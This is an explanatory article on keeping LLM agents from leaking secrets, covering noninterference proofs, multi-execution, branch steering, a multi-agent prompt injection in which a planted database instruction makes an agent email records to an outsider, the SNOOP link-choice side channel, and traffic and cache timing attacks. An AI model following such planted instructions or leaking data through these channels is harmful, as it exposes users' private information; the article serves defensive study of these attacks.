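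LLMbda prevents the two-variable trick by stopping the run. In one of its examples, a program sends a model a message to remember that x is false. Then, only if a secret is true, it tries to send a second message saying that x is true. Because the conversation is public and the choice to send the second message depends on the secret, the interpreter blocks that message and ends the program with an error.

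The theorem permits the leak that comes from stopping, which can reveal something because this program would have finished if the secret had been false. Since language models choose their words partly at random, the theorem compares the probabilities of what an observer might see. For two inputs that differ only in their secrets, these probabilities must match apart from differences that unfinished runs could account for. Garby and colleagues also prove that the difference, on a standard scale from 0 to 1, is at most the average of the two probabilities that a run does not finish. If 2% of runs fail to finish with one secret and 4% with the other, the difference is at most 0.03.

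The limit applies to a single run. CaMeL's retry loop is outside the part of the system that tracks labels, and Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker could use it to repeat a one-bit leak until they had the whole secret. In LLMbda, the retry loop is part of the labelled program.

The theorem covers final values and conversations, so this guarantee also leaves out how long a run takes. The theorem also assumes that all data sources are part of the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation. A real chat service or website can have effects that the proof does not represent.

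### Is noninterference too strict for agents?

Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as too restrictive. They argue that it would essentially ban any tool call that may write public data after any call that may read secret data. *PACE* (2026), which controls agents' tool calls, uses a probabilistic form of noninterference as a standard for comparison but does not claim to achieve it.

The argument is right about an agent with one continuous conversation, because anything in the conversation may influence whatever the model does next. But an agent does not have to work that way. An LLMbda program can copy the conversation, read the closure file in the copy, and then discard the copy. The result of that work stays restricted, but the main conversation is still public. The assistant can therefore post the kitchen notice afterwards, even though the interpreter labels decisions as well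 as data. Noninterference forbids only those public actions that depend on the secret. (If the work in the copy got stuck, the notice would not go out, which is the leak through unfinished runs again.)

Garby and colleagues tested an agent called Randori, written in LLMbda, on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, with three attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded when there was no attack.

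| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, checks on | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| CaMeL, checks off | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| CaMeL, checks on | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Randori completed about as many tasks with its checks on as CaMeL did with no checks. The uncertainty is large, roughly 19 to 27 percentage points either way, but the results give no reason to think that labelling decisions must make an agent useless.

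Randori's results are weaker evidence about protecting secrets, because the policies that Garby and colleagues describe for these tasks mainly stop untrusted data from triggering payments, rather than stopping private data from reaching the wrong person. Some of Randori's success also depends on exceptions: when its planning model writes a program, it can declare that the program may trust a particular piece of outside data. Without these exceptions, Randori's success rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. The equivalent exception for confidentiality would let the model declare that Cara may see something from a restricted file, and few offices would want to leave that decision to a model.

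Some tasks can't be done without such an exception, however well the system tracks labels. If Ana asks the assistant to offer Cara a meeting time, the times it offers depend on Ana's private calendar. This violates noninterference, though Ana presumably accepts it. Garby and colleagues report a similar difficulty with TypeGuard, another system for controlling agents, which completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them. Its developers observed that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

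A more practical rule is to require noninterference except where someone has approved a release. *PerMIT*, by Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), applies a similar rule to untrusted data in an agent's long-term memory. Blocking all influence from that memory would prevent legitimate tasks, so a person or a checking model sees the exact value and decides whether the agent may use it. Jiang and colleagues prove that the agent behaves identically in two runs that differ only in their untrusted data, provided that this confirmation step shows the same things and receives the same decisions in both. A version for secrets would guarantee that what Cara sees depends on the closure file only through releases that Ana has approved.

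### Running the agent once for each audience

Another approach is to hide restricted files from the assistant while it works for the shared channel. This protects metadata as well as content, because a file the assistant has not read cannot affect a post's length, its formatting, or whether the post appears.

Secure multi-execution does this by running the same program several times. Suppose the assistant runs once for the shared channel and once privately for Ana and Ben. The channel run receives only what all three colleagues may read, and the system keeps only its posts to the channel. The private run also receives the closure file, and the system keeps only its messages to Ana and Ben. If the private run posts the agenda in the channel, the system discards the post.

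Algehed and Flanagan (2020), in *Transparent IFC Enforcement*, write the general rule as:

ME[p](x) = ⋃ { p(x↓ℓ)@ℓ }

Here p is the program, x is all of its input and ℓ is a security label, which in the office corresponds to an audience. The expression x↓ℓ is the part of the input that this audience may read, and @ℓ keeps only the output meant for them. The system runs p once for each label and combines the results.

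Multi-execution works without checking whether a program leaks. If the program already satisfies noninterference, its output stays the same, because its channel posts never depended on the missing data. This property, called transparency, holds as long as the program can still finish without the restricted data. If the program does leak, multi-execution changes its behavior. In the agenda example, the channel run cannot open the closure file, so it might skip the post or report that the file is missing, but what it does cannot depend on whether the team is closing.

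Algehed and Flanagan prove that any secure and transparent method can be turned into multi-execution with only a polynomial slowdown. So if multi-execution has no efficient implementation, no other secure and transparent method has one either. Their construction applies the other method once to find which labels its outputs have, then runs the original program once for each of those labels. The list of labels is safe to use because it comes from output that is already secure.

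Algehed and Flanagan also prove that no black-box method, which can only run the program and look at the results, can be both secure and transparent with polynomial overhead. The number of label combinations grows exponentially with the number of differently restricted sources, and ten sources can produce up to 1,024. An efficient method must therefore leave some combinations untested, and someone can build a program that leaks on exactly one of those. Algehed and Flanagan conjecture that looking inside the program would not help.

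This matters less in a small office. If the assistant writes only to the shared channel and to Ana and Ben, two runs are enough, and they need at most twice as many model calls. The runs could share their work until one of them opens a restricted file. But the list of audiences has to be fixed in advance. If the system saved money by starting the channel run only when the private run had tried to post there, whether the channel run happened could depend on the secret. It would in the agenda example, because the private run tries to post to the channel only if the team is closing.

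A private run can also affect when the channel's posts appear. Under Algehed and Flanagan's definition, there is no output until every run has finished, so a private run that got stuck would hold up the posts. If the system releases each run's output separately, a slow private run can still delay the channel run when both share a busy machine. The theorems also cover only programs that take all their input at the start, whereas an agent keeps receiving new messages and tool results. Actions may also be duplicated. For example, if both runs are allowed to book a meeting room, they may book two.

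The assistant also becomes less useful to Cara. When she asks how many desks her team should book for the spring, the channel run has no information about the closure, so it gives her a number straight away. The answer doesn't reveal the closure, but she may book desks for a team that won't exist. Any assistant that satisfies noninterference towards Cara has this problem, because it must answer her as it would without that information.

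Fan and colleagues follow the same principle without running the whole agent several times, by using separate conversations in which each person's reply draws only on what that person may see. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, by Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), applies the principle to what the planning model can read. In their system, TACIT, the model writes code instead of calling tools directly, and restricted data arrives in a sealed container. The model can apply a function to the contents only if the function has no side effects, such as writing a file or contacting a website. The result stays sealed. A compiler checks these rules before the code runs.

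As with FIDES's variables, the planning model can pass the closure file to another model for a summary without reading it, so it cannot base its next step on the contents. Errors could still leak information, since a calculation might fail for one secret and succeed for another. TACIT catches errors and turns them into ordinary values, which can also be sealed. But the time a calculation takes can still depend on the secret, so an observer who can time it may learn something about the secret.

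### Branch steering

CaMeL fixes its plan before reading untrusted data, but the plan can still contain conditional branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) introduced the term branch steering for attacks that exploit them. The attacker plants content, such as a misleading image on a web page, that makes a condition in the plan come out the way the attacker wants. The agent then takes a harmful branch that the plan already contains.

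*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tested these attacks on 101 tasks for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against standard agents and 89.5% of the time against agents that separated planning from untrusted data, so the separation helped little. A new design, COBRA, limits in advance which parameters and destinations each branch may use. It reduced the success rate to zero while keeping 97% of the agents' usefulness on ordinary tasks.

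Systems with several agents have the same problem and another that is easier to fix. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that CaMeL protected individually. One fetched job applicants' records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent summarized the records and included the summary in its request to a third agent, which sent notifications. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it followed the planted instruction and emailed the records to an outsider.

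Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps labels attached to the data. Across five models, prompt injection attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. But untrusted data can still determine which of two planned requests one agent sends to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues do not count this as a failure of their guarantee, which only prevents untrusted data from adding new steps to the plan.

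Branch steering occurs when untrusted data influences an action, and an implicit flow occurs when secret data does. The same decision can involve both. Suppose a coordinating agent consults a legal agent only if Cara's team is closing. The request might contain only a public question about notice periods, but anyone who can see that the legal agent is busy learns something about the closure. To prevent this, the request would have to carry the label on the coordinating agent's decision as well as the labels on the request's data. COBRA's limits on destinations would not be enough, because an observer can still distinguish two permitted branches if they lead to different visible actions.

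### Releasing a limited answer

When a public action has to depend on a secret, a system can at least limit how much of the secret it uses. FIDES does this by restricting a separate model to a fixed form of answer. An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a choice among eight categories carries at most three bits. FIDES ranks these forms by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no answers below longer lists of options and free text at the top. A policy can then let a yes-or-no answer influence a public post while blocking free text from the same file.

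The limit applies to each answer, not to the total. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to identify one employee in a staff of a thousand. FIDES's labels do not count answers. When FIDES combines two labels, it keeps whichever form can carry more information, so a conversation with ten yes-or-no answers still has the label "yes or no". Limiting the total requires a separate counter that follows the secret across conversations. Restricting the form of an answer also does not limit how long the separate model takes to produce it.

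Garby and colleagues also object that when a policy lets a small answer through, nobody can tell from that run whether it was a harmless release that the designer intended or a leak, because the two look the same. They note that Costa and colleagues left this option switched off in their tests, so the FIDES results do not show how well it works.

A one-bit limit gives no protection for the closure, but the label can still record that a yes-or-no answer from the file influenced the decision to post the agenda. A policy could use this record to require that Ana be asked, before anything is posted, whether Cara may learn the answer. Without the record, Ana might approve the post because the agenda looks harmless.

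## How much can an agent's choices, ordering, timing and lengths reveal?

How much an observer can learn from an agent's behaviour depends on how many different things the agent might visibly do and how reliably each corresponds to a particular secret. Noise makes some signals much less reliable than others. In experiments on web-browsing agents, the choice of link revealed most of what it theoretically could, while the timing of requests revealed little.

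### Counting the possible outcomes

An agent that chooses one of k options can reveal at most log₂ k bits, because n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. The same limit applies whether the options are answers, links, or distinguishable lengths, delays or message counts. Choosing whether to send a message is a choice between two options, so it can reveal at most one bit.

The number of possible orders grows much faster. An agent listing m items can put any of the m first, any of the remaining m − 1 second, and so on, which gives m! orders (m × (m − 1) × … × 1). The order can therefore reveal at most log₂(m!) bits.

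| What varies | Distinguishable outcomes | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a post appears | 2 | 1 |
| Which of 8 links the agent follows | 8 | 3 |
| Delay of 1 to 60 seconds, to the nearest second | 60 | 5.9 |
| Order of 5 items | 120 | 6.9 |
| Length of 1 to 1,000 characters | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Order of 10 items | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |

If two features can vary independently, their limits in bits add up. An agent that picks one of four links after one of eight distinguishable delays has 32 possible outcomes, or five bits. But no signal can reveal more about a secret than the secret contains. The order of ten bullet points could carry 21.8 bits, but Cara can learn at most one bit from it about whether her team will close.

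*Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (Heusser and Malacaria, 2010) applies this kind of count to ordinary programs. It groups together the possible secrets that produce the same visible output. With k groups, the program's capacity is log₂ k bits. For example, a program might take a secret number from 0 to 15 and show its remainder after division by 4. There are four possible remainders, so an observer learns two of the secret's four bits.

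Capacity measures the worst-case leak. A password check has two possible outcomes, so its capacity is one bit, but a single guess at a random 64-bit password leaks only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because the guess is almost certain to be wrong. The check leaks a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely beforehand.

Heusser and Malacaria used software to check, from a program's code, how many groups the program could distinguish. A language model is too large for this analysis and chooses its words partly at random, so researchers have to measure an agent's leaks by running it many times and counting how often an observer guesses right.

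### What gets through the noise

Suppose that the assistant usually answers Cara's question about desks slowly if her team is closing and quickly if it is staying, but that one answer in four goes the other way. If she takes a slow answer to mean "closing" and a quick one to mean "staying", she is wrong 25% of the time. The uncertainty that remains, in bits, depends on this error rate, e:

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

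When e is 0, she is certain and H(e) is 0. When e is 50%, she has learned nothing from the answer and H(e) is 1.

Mutual information measures what she gains. It is her uncertainty about the secret before the observation, minus her average uncertainty afterwards:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here X is the secret and Y is what Cara sees. She starts at even odds, which is one bit of uncertainty. After one answer, her uncertainty is H(0.25), or 0.81 bits, so she has learned 0.19 bits.

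Claude Shannon defined the capacity of a noisy channel in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) as the most information that any pattern of use can get through it. For a yes-or-no signal that flips in either direction with the same probability e, the best pattern uses both values equally often, and the capacity is:

C = 1 − H(e)

In Shannon's example, a system sends 1,000 binary symbols a second and noise changes 1% of them. Only 919 bits a second get through, rather than the 990 left after subtracting the errors, because the recipient does not know which symbols are wrong. At a 50% error rate, the recipient could do as well by flipping a coin, so no information gets through, even though subtracting the errors would give 500 bits a second.

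Metere warns against calculating capacity from accuracy in a small test. If a defence has destroyed a signal, the observer is right half the time on average, but she will probably score slightly above or below half in any one test. The capacity formula gives a small positive result either way, so it can never show that a defence has closed a channel completely. Metere instead calculates mutual information from a count of which bits the attacker sent and which the observer recovered, and corrects for sample size.

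Mutual information is also an average, which makes it a poor guide to a single observation. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that the average suits a channel that people use many times, but an attacker may see only one output or a few. An alternative measure is how much one observation improves the observer's best guess. The calculation takes the probability of each possible observation under the secret that makes it most likely, and adds these probabilities together. For Cara, a slow answer has a probability of 0.75 if her team is closing, and a quick one has a probability of 0.75 if it is staying. The total is 1.5, so one answer makes her 1.5 times as likely to guess correctly, raising her chance from 50% to 75%. That sounds more serious than 0.19 bits, which is the mutual information for the same answer. Moskowitz and Kang, in *Covert Channels*, also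 argue that capacity alone is not enough to judge how vulnerable a system is, and propose an additional measure called the "small message criterion".

### How small leaks add up

Cara can learn more by asking about desks today, parking tomorrow and catering the day after, then going with the conclusion that most of the answers support. If each answer has an independent 25% chance of pointing to the wrong conclusion, the majority will be wrong 15.6% of the time with three answers, 4.9% with nine and 0.6% with 21.

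A hijacked agent chooses what to send, so it can use more efficient codes than simple repetition, which is all that someone observing an honest agent can rely on. Shannon proved that with suitable coding, a sender can transmit at any rate below a channel's capacity with as few errors as desired, provided the messages are long enough. He showed only that such codes exist, but engineers have since found practical ones. At a capacity of 0.19 bits per signal, 1,000 signals can carry up to about 190 bits, which is more than the length of a 128-bit encryption key.

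Repetition helps only to the extent that the errors are independent. If the server is busy all week, every answer Cara gets will arrive late, and asking more often will make her more confident in the wrong conclusion. She could correct for this by comparing her delays with those of a colleague whose team is not affected.

### Six signals from a browsing agent

Liang and colleagues describe an attack called SNOOP, in which a website infers a user's question from the links an agent follows. The attacker runs the website and sees only the requests that reach it. The attacker can also add a link or pop-up to another page the agent will read, but doesn't know the user's question or that page's topic, and cannot change the agent or its model.

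Before building the full attack, Liang and colleagues compared six signals that such a website could observe, using the question about influenza and COVID-19 in children. A page offered four references, only one of which matched what the agent wanted, and the attacker tried to infer which one. Identifying one of four takes two bits. For each signal, they designed the page so that the agent's behaviour would depend on the reference it wanted, and they changed which behaviour stood for which reference between trials.

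The first column of figures in the table gives the share of trials that produced any signal. The second gives the share of those trials in which the attacker inferred the right reference. The last column is an estimate, calculated by applying 1 − H(e) to the measured bit error rate.

| Signal | Trials with a signal (%) | Correct inferences (%) | Bit error rate (%) | Estimated information per bit sent |
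|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of link | 98.7 | 93.8 | 3.6 | 0.78 |
| Presence of a request | 95.8 | 89.6 | 6.2 | 0.66 |
| Number of requests | 90.2 | 73.5 | 16.8 | 0.35 |
| Order of requests | 94.1 | 67.9 | 20.4 | 0.27 |
| Amount downloaded | 41.5 | 62.4 | 22.7 | 0.23 |
| Timing of a request | 87.3 | 58.6 | 26.1 | 0.17 |

The estimates are slightly too low because they assume that errors are symmetric, with a 0 turning into a 1 as often as a 1 turns into a 0, and that errors are independent. Neither assumption is quite true. The main source of error for presence is a missed request, which can only turn a yes into a no. If every error were of that kind, about 0.72 bits would get through instead of 0.66. The errors also cluster. The attacker got both timing bits right in 58.6% of trials, compared with the 54.6% expected if the errors were independent.

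The estimates also exclude trials that produced no signal. This matters most for download size, because an agent that always fetches whole files reveals nothing through the amount it fetches. Counting the excluded trials as zero bits lowers the estimate for size from 0.23 to about 0.09 bits, below the estimate for timing.

### Why choice is more reliable than timing

The link an agent chooses depends directly on what information it is looking for, and the website's log records that choice exactly. If the agent requests the page on immune response, the log shows that page however long the request takes to arrive. Timing reveals the agent's decisions less clearly, because the website can measure only the total delay, which also includes the time the model takes to write its output and the time the request spends on the network.

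Other signals are less reliable because of how agents handle requests. An agent that already has a copy of a page may not request it again, which makes the request count inaccurate. If an agent sends several requests at once, they may arrive out of order.

An attacker who relied on timing would need to take a majority vote over about 13 independent observations to match the reliability of a single choice. At the measured average of 26.5 seconds per attempt, this would take nearly six minutes, compared with 6.4 seconds for the choice.

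Choice has its own weakness, which is that the agent may find more than one link relevant. When Liang and colleagues increased the number of links from 4 to 16, the attacker's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 50%. When the links overlapped in meaning, it fell from 62% to 13%. If wrong picks are spread evenly over the other links, the information in one choice among k links is:

log₂ k − H(e) − e log₂(k − 1)

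Here e is the share of wrong picks. Increasing the number of distinct links from 4 to 16 doubles the theoretical limit from 2 bits to 4, but lowers the result from about 1.57 bits to about 1.05.

Asking a sequence of small questions works better than offering all the detailed options at once. For a secret four levels of detail deep, Liang and colleagues found that narrowing it down one level at a time gave the right answer in 49% of cases, compared with 14% when all the options were offered together.

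### From a few links to the user's question

SNOOP uses this step-by-step approach. It starts with broad subjects, such as health or finance, and each choice determines the options on the next page. If an agent chooses stress, for example, the next page might offer references on stress from work, family, money or study. SNOOP takes these options from public reference databases and uses a language model to fill gaps. It saves its place between visits, so if an agent ignores a page, SNOOP can try again, return to a broader subject or resume another line of questions. At the end, a language model guesses the user's question from the chosen links.

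Liang and colleagues tested two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenHands, and two research agents, IterResearch and Open Deep Research, each with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The tasks were 500 questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 378 turns of conversation from iKAT, a collection in which 26 invented users have detailed personal profiles. For the conversations, they also used SNOOP to try to reconstruct the user's profile, such as where they live and what they do for work. All the agents used a saved copy of the web, so they saw the same pages.

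The main score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the attacker's conclusions that are correct) with recall (the share of the true facts that the attacker found). For questions, the researchers compared the concepts in the reconstruction with those in the original. A close but broader concept earned half a point, such as "endocrine disease" when the user had asked about type 2 diabetes. The table shows averages over the three models, and its first column gives the share of questions from which SNOOP obtained a usable series of choices.

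| Agent | StackExchange: usable choices (%) | StackExchange: question F1 | iKAT: question F1 | iKAT: profile F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 92 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| OpenHands | 100 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| IterResearch | 97 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Open Deep Research | 88 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Average | 94 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

How much was revealed depended more on the agent than on the model. Codex revealed the most, possibly because it calls its web tools directly and so exposes each decision in turn. Liang and colleagues suggest that research agents, which summarise material as they work and hand parts of the work to other agents, may hide some of the detail.

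SNOOP was better at identifying what a question was about than what the user wanted done. When it assigned each question one of six purposes, such as explaining, comparing or recommending, it was right 70% of the time on StackExchange and 65% on iKAT. Results also varied by subject. On StackExchange, F1 was 0.93 for finance but 0.63 for technology, perhaps because the links SNOOP offered were easier to tell apart in some subjects.

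These scores came from a narrow channel. SNOOP used about 6.5 pages of links per StackExchange question. If each page had offered four links, the choices could have carried at most 13 bits, enough to distinguish about 8,000 possibilities. A written question contains much more information than that. The attacker's own labels and language model supply the rest, much as a good player of twenty questions can name an object from a few yes-or-no answers.

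The language model might simply have been guessing, so Liang and colleagues replaced the agent's real choices with random ones, using Codex with GPT-5.5. F1 on StackExchange fell from 0.81 to 0.10. When they gave the model only general information about the subject area, it scored 0.13. Nearly all the detail therefore came from the agent's choices. The 0.81 is lower than Codex's score in the table partly because this test counted questions without usable choices as zero.

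The tests are weaker evidence of how often an attacker could get started. Liang and colleagues first ran the agents to find out which pages they visited early in their searches, then added their link to 2,600 of those pages. A real attacker would have to guess which pages the agents would visit and find a way to change them. On the other hand, Liang and colleagues used the same link everywhere and ignored which page the agent had come from. An attacker who put a different link on each page could learn the general subject of a search before offering the agent any options.

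A user would have had little reason to notice the attack. With Codex and GPT-5.5, the agent's answers covered 87% of the concepts in the reference answers, compared with 93% without the attack, and the median answer was 1.3 times as long.

### Why four defences made so little difference

Liang and colleagues also ran SNOOP against FIDES and three other existing defences. Spotlighting marks text from the web so that the model can recognise it as untrusted. Firewalls removes suspected instructions from incoming tool results and unnecessary private details from outgoing requests. Task Shield uses a model to judge whether each tool call contributes to the user's task. The table gives F1 under each defence, with the researchers' own remedy, Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval, in the last row.

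| Defence | StackExchange questions | iKAT questions | iKAT profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Spotlighting | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Firewalls | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Task Shield | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| FIDES | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

None of the four reduced F1 by more than 0.03. (The paper's abstract gives the change as "less than 0.03", but several of the measured drops are exactly 0.03.) They had a slightly larger effect on how often SNOOP worked at all, reducing the share of questions with usable choices by up to seven percentage points.

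The first three defences check for features that a SNOOP attack doesn't require. Its pages contain no instructions to ignore the user or send data anywhere, only references that might be useful. The agent requests addresses taken from the attacker's own page, so Firewalls finds no private details in them to remove. The requests also meet Task Shield's test, because reading a relevant reference does contribute to the task. The leak is an implicit flow, in which the private question affects which harmless request the agent makes.

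The FIDES result is harder to interpret. Costa and colleagues normally treat the user's messages as public, but Liang and colleagues labelled the question confidential for their test. A strict recipient check would have blocked every request to an outside site, and SNOOP would have recovered nothing. Yet SNOOP obtained usable choices from 92% of the StackExchange questions, compared with 94% with no defence.

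The policy in the test must therefore have allowed requests that the strict check would block. Some such exception was unavoidable, because a research agent has to contact websites to do its job. But the result shows only how FIDES performs with a permissive policy for web requests, not that its labels failed to mark the question as confidential.

The comparison is fair for someone deciding what to install, because an agent's operator might well assume that one of these defences would keep a user's questions private. But the defences were built mostly to stop planted instructions and direct disclosure, and the comparison does not fairly measure how well they do that. FIDES, for example, does not claim to stop implicit flows. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the defences to a new setting may have changed how well they work.

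### Downloading every link

Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval (SOR) is designed to make an agent's web requests independent of the agent's choices. It changes the software that fetches web pages, not the agent's reasoning. When the agent opens a page, SOR downloads the resources that the page links to, up to a fixed limit, whatever the user has asked. The agent then chooses among the saved copies, so its choice isn't visible to the website. For example, if SOR always requests all four links on a page, the requests don't reveal which one the agent chose.

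Eventually the agent needs a resource that SOR has not saved. SOR then fetches it in random order with other resources chosen independently of the task. These decoys hide which resource the agent needed, but the request for it is still among those sent.

This mixing cut precision on StackExchange questions from 0.87 to 0.29 but barely changed recall, which went from 0.92 to 0.91. The attacker still found nearly all the true concepts, but with more than two false ones for each true one. For user profiles, precision fell from 0.75 to 0.27. Recall rose from 0.87 to 0.99, because an attacker who sees requests for almost everything will list almost every true fact.

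Such a list has a low F1 score, and it is a poor reconstruction for an attacker who knows nothing else about the user. Someone with other information could learn more from it. If a site's log suggests that a visitor is interested in diabetes, hair loss and buying a car, an employer who already suspects that the visitor has diabetes gains some support for that suspicion, though less than before.

A site can also rule out decoys by comparing repeated requests. Suppose an agent needs one of 16 resources. Fetching it alone reveals four bits. If SOR adds three random decoys, the site learns only that the needed resource is one of four, which is two bits. But if the agent needs the same resource in a later session and SOR picks new decoys, each old decoy has only a one-in-five chance of reappearing. On average, 0.6 of the three original decoys reappear in the second session, and 0.12 appear in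 all of the first three. The site must recognise the same user to make this comparison, and saved copies make repeated requests less common, but a person with a long-term illness may return to the same subject for months. Keeping the same decoys for the same resource would prevent the site from ruling them out this way.

SOR also does not hide that the agent visited the site, when it visited, or, if the attacker uses a different link on each page, which page it came from. Each further batch of requests shows the site's operator that the saved copies were not enough.

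The main drawback of SOR is extra downloading. It raised the average number of pages fetched per question from 6.5 to 27.9 on StackExchange and from 5.9 to 26.4 on iKAT. Downloading doesn't require a language model, but the agents still used 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. Time spent on model calls rose by about 30%, from 224 to 285 seconds per question on StackExchange. Following every link is also risky, because opening a link on a badly designed site can trigger an action, such as cancelling a subscription.

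SOR suits web browsing because an agent can usually download pages it doesn't need without confusing anybody. It would not work for the assistant's messages, because the assistant cannot send Cara every reply it might have written and let her ignore the wrong ones. To hide the differences between those replies, the assistant has to make them look alike, for example by padding them to the same length.

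## What can someone watching encrypted traffic learn?

Someone who sees only encrypted traffic can often work out which language model a person is using, what the conversation is about, and what kind of task an agent is doing. In some tests, observers also reconstructed much of a reply's wording. Recipient checks cannot prevent this because the observer does not need to receive any message.

Suppose Ana privately asks the assistant whether Cara's team will close. The answer goes only to Ana, who is allowed to read the closure file, so the permission check allows it. On its way to her laptop, the answer crosses the office wireless network, which somebody else may be monitoring. Because this observer isn't a recipient, the program doesn't know about them and can't look up their permissions.

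The check can also come too late. Many agents use a model that runs on another company's servers, so a draft message crosses the network before the program can compare R with S. Even if the program then blocks the message, an observer has already seen the traffic that carried the draft.

### Why encryption leaves sizes and times visible

Most internet services encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS). *Whisper Leak* gives the relationship between the size of a piece of data before and after encryption as:

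size(encrypted) = size(original) + C

C is a small constant, so anyone who knows it can subtract it from the encrypted size to get the original size. TLS protects the content of a message but not its length, so this isn't a flaw in the cryptography.

The observer learns little more than the total size of a document that arrives in one piece. Chat services reveal more because they stream their replies. A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word, and the service sends tokens as the model produces them so that the reader doesn't have to wait for the whole reply. If each token travels in its own packet, a reply of 300 tokens gives the observer the sizes and arrival times of 300 packets.

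In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) worked out the packet sizes for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Each packet from its chatbot contained one token and 102 bytes of fixed material. DeepSeek's API, the interface that other companies' software uses, put up to three tokens in a packet, with about 264 bytes of fixed material for each token. An 804-byte packet therefore held three tokens totalling 12 characters, since 804 = 3 × 264 + 12.

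### From token lengths to topics

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky, 2024) showed that an observer could recover text from an AI assistant's encrypted replies. The observer works out the length of each token from the packet sizes, then uses a language model trained for the purpose to write sentences whose tokens have the same lengths. Many sentences fit any given pattern, but few of them are plausible replies from an assistant. The attack depended on knowing how a service divided tokens among packets, and some services later changed how they did this.

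*Whisper Leak*, which two Microsoft researchers published in November 2025, tests a more modest attack, in which the observer only wants to know whether a conversation is about one chosen topic. The observer might work for an internet provider or a government, or be sitting in the same café. The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and put each one to a model 100 times, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and times, and tested them on versions of the question that were not in the training data.

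They repeated this for 28 models and scored each attack on how well it caught the target conversations while avoiding false alarms. A perfect score is 100%, and the paper puts random guessing at 50%. The best attack scored above 97% on 17 of the models, including models from OpenAI, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. (According to the paper's text, 17 models had scores above 98%, but its table shows only 12.) Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%).

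Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral's large model, one classifier scored 100% using only sizes and 64% using only times. The exceptions were the Gemini models, which sent many tokens in each packet. This hid individual token lengths, and timing was at least as useful as size to most of the classifiers.

### When the topic is rare

A high score doesn't guarantee that an observer can find a rare conversation. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, even a small rate of false alarms will produce far more wrong hits than right ones. The Microsoft researchers therefore estimated precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, for a mixture of 10,000 unrelated conversations to each target. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision if the observer accepted catching only 5% to 20% of the target conversations. For eight of these,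 projected precision stayed at 100% even when the observer caught half.

These projections are less certain than they look because a single false alarm can change them greatly. The published percentages are consistent with a test on about 2,340 unrelated conversations. If the classifier flagged none of them, the projected precision is 100%. If it flagged one, the false alarm rate is about 4.3 per 10,000, and the projected precision for an observer who catches half the targets falls to 10.5%. The paper reports that figure for OpenAI's o1-mini, and 100% when the observer catches only a fifth of the targets.

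Zero false alarms in 2,340 conversations is also compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to 13 per 10,000. At that rate, an observer who caught a fifth of the target conversations would get more than 60 false alarms for each hit. The researchers advise reading the projections conservatively. The test shows that the topic has a recognisable pattern, but not that a government could pick out everyone who asks about it without accusing many others.

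But the observer may have fewer conversations to search. Someone in Ana's office who suspects that she is asking about a closure has only a few people and a few days to consider, so a classifier with occasional false alarms is still useful.

### Server shortcuts that make timing depend on content

Timing varies with content partly because model providers use shortcuts to save computing power. One is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in a single step. *Beyond Data Privacy* explains that the reply arrives faster when the main model accepts more of the draft. The small model guesses predictable text more accurately, so packet timing reveals how predictable each part of the reply is. Stock legal phrases, for instance, may arrive in larger groups of tokens than an unusual name.

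The second shortcut is a shared cache. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can answer, and a server can save the results. If the next prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses them and the first token arrives sooner. An attacker can send prompts and time the replies. A fast reply suggests that somebody else has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The attacker can then extend the guess to uncover more of that prompt.

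The cache attack doesn't require access to anyone's network traffic, but the attacker must be able to send prompts to a server whose cache the victim also uses. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this comparison. But Cara and Ana could still be customers of the same office assistant, so the operator would have to separate caches by user or by reader set, not just by company.

### From topics to text

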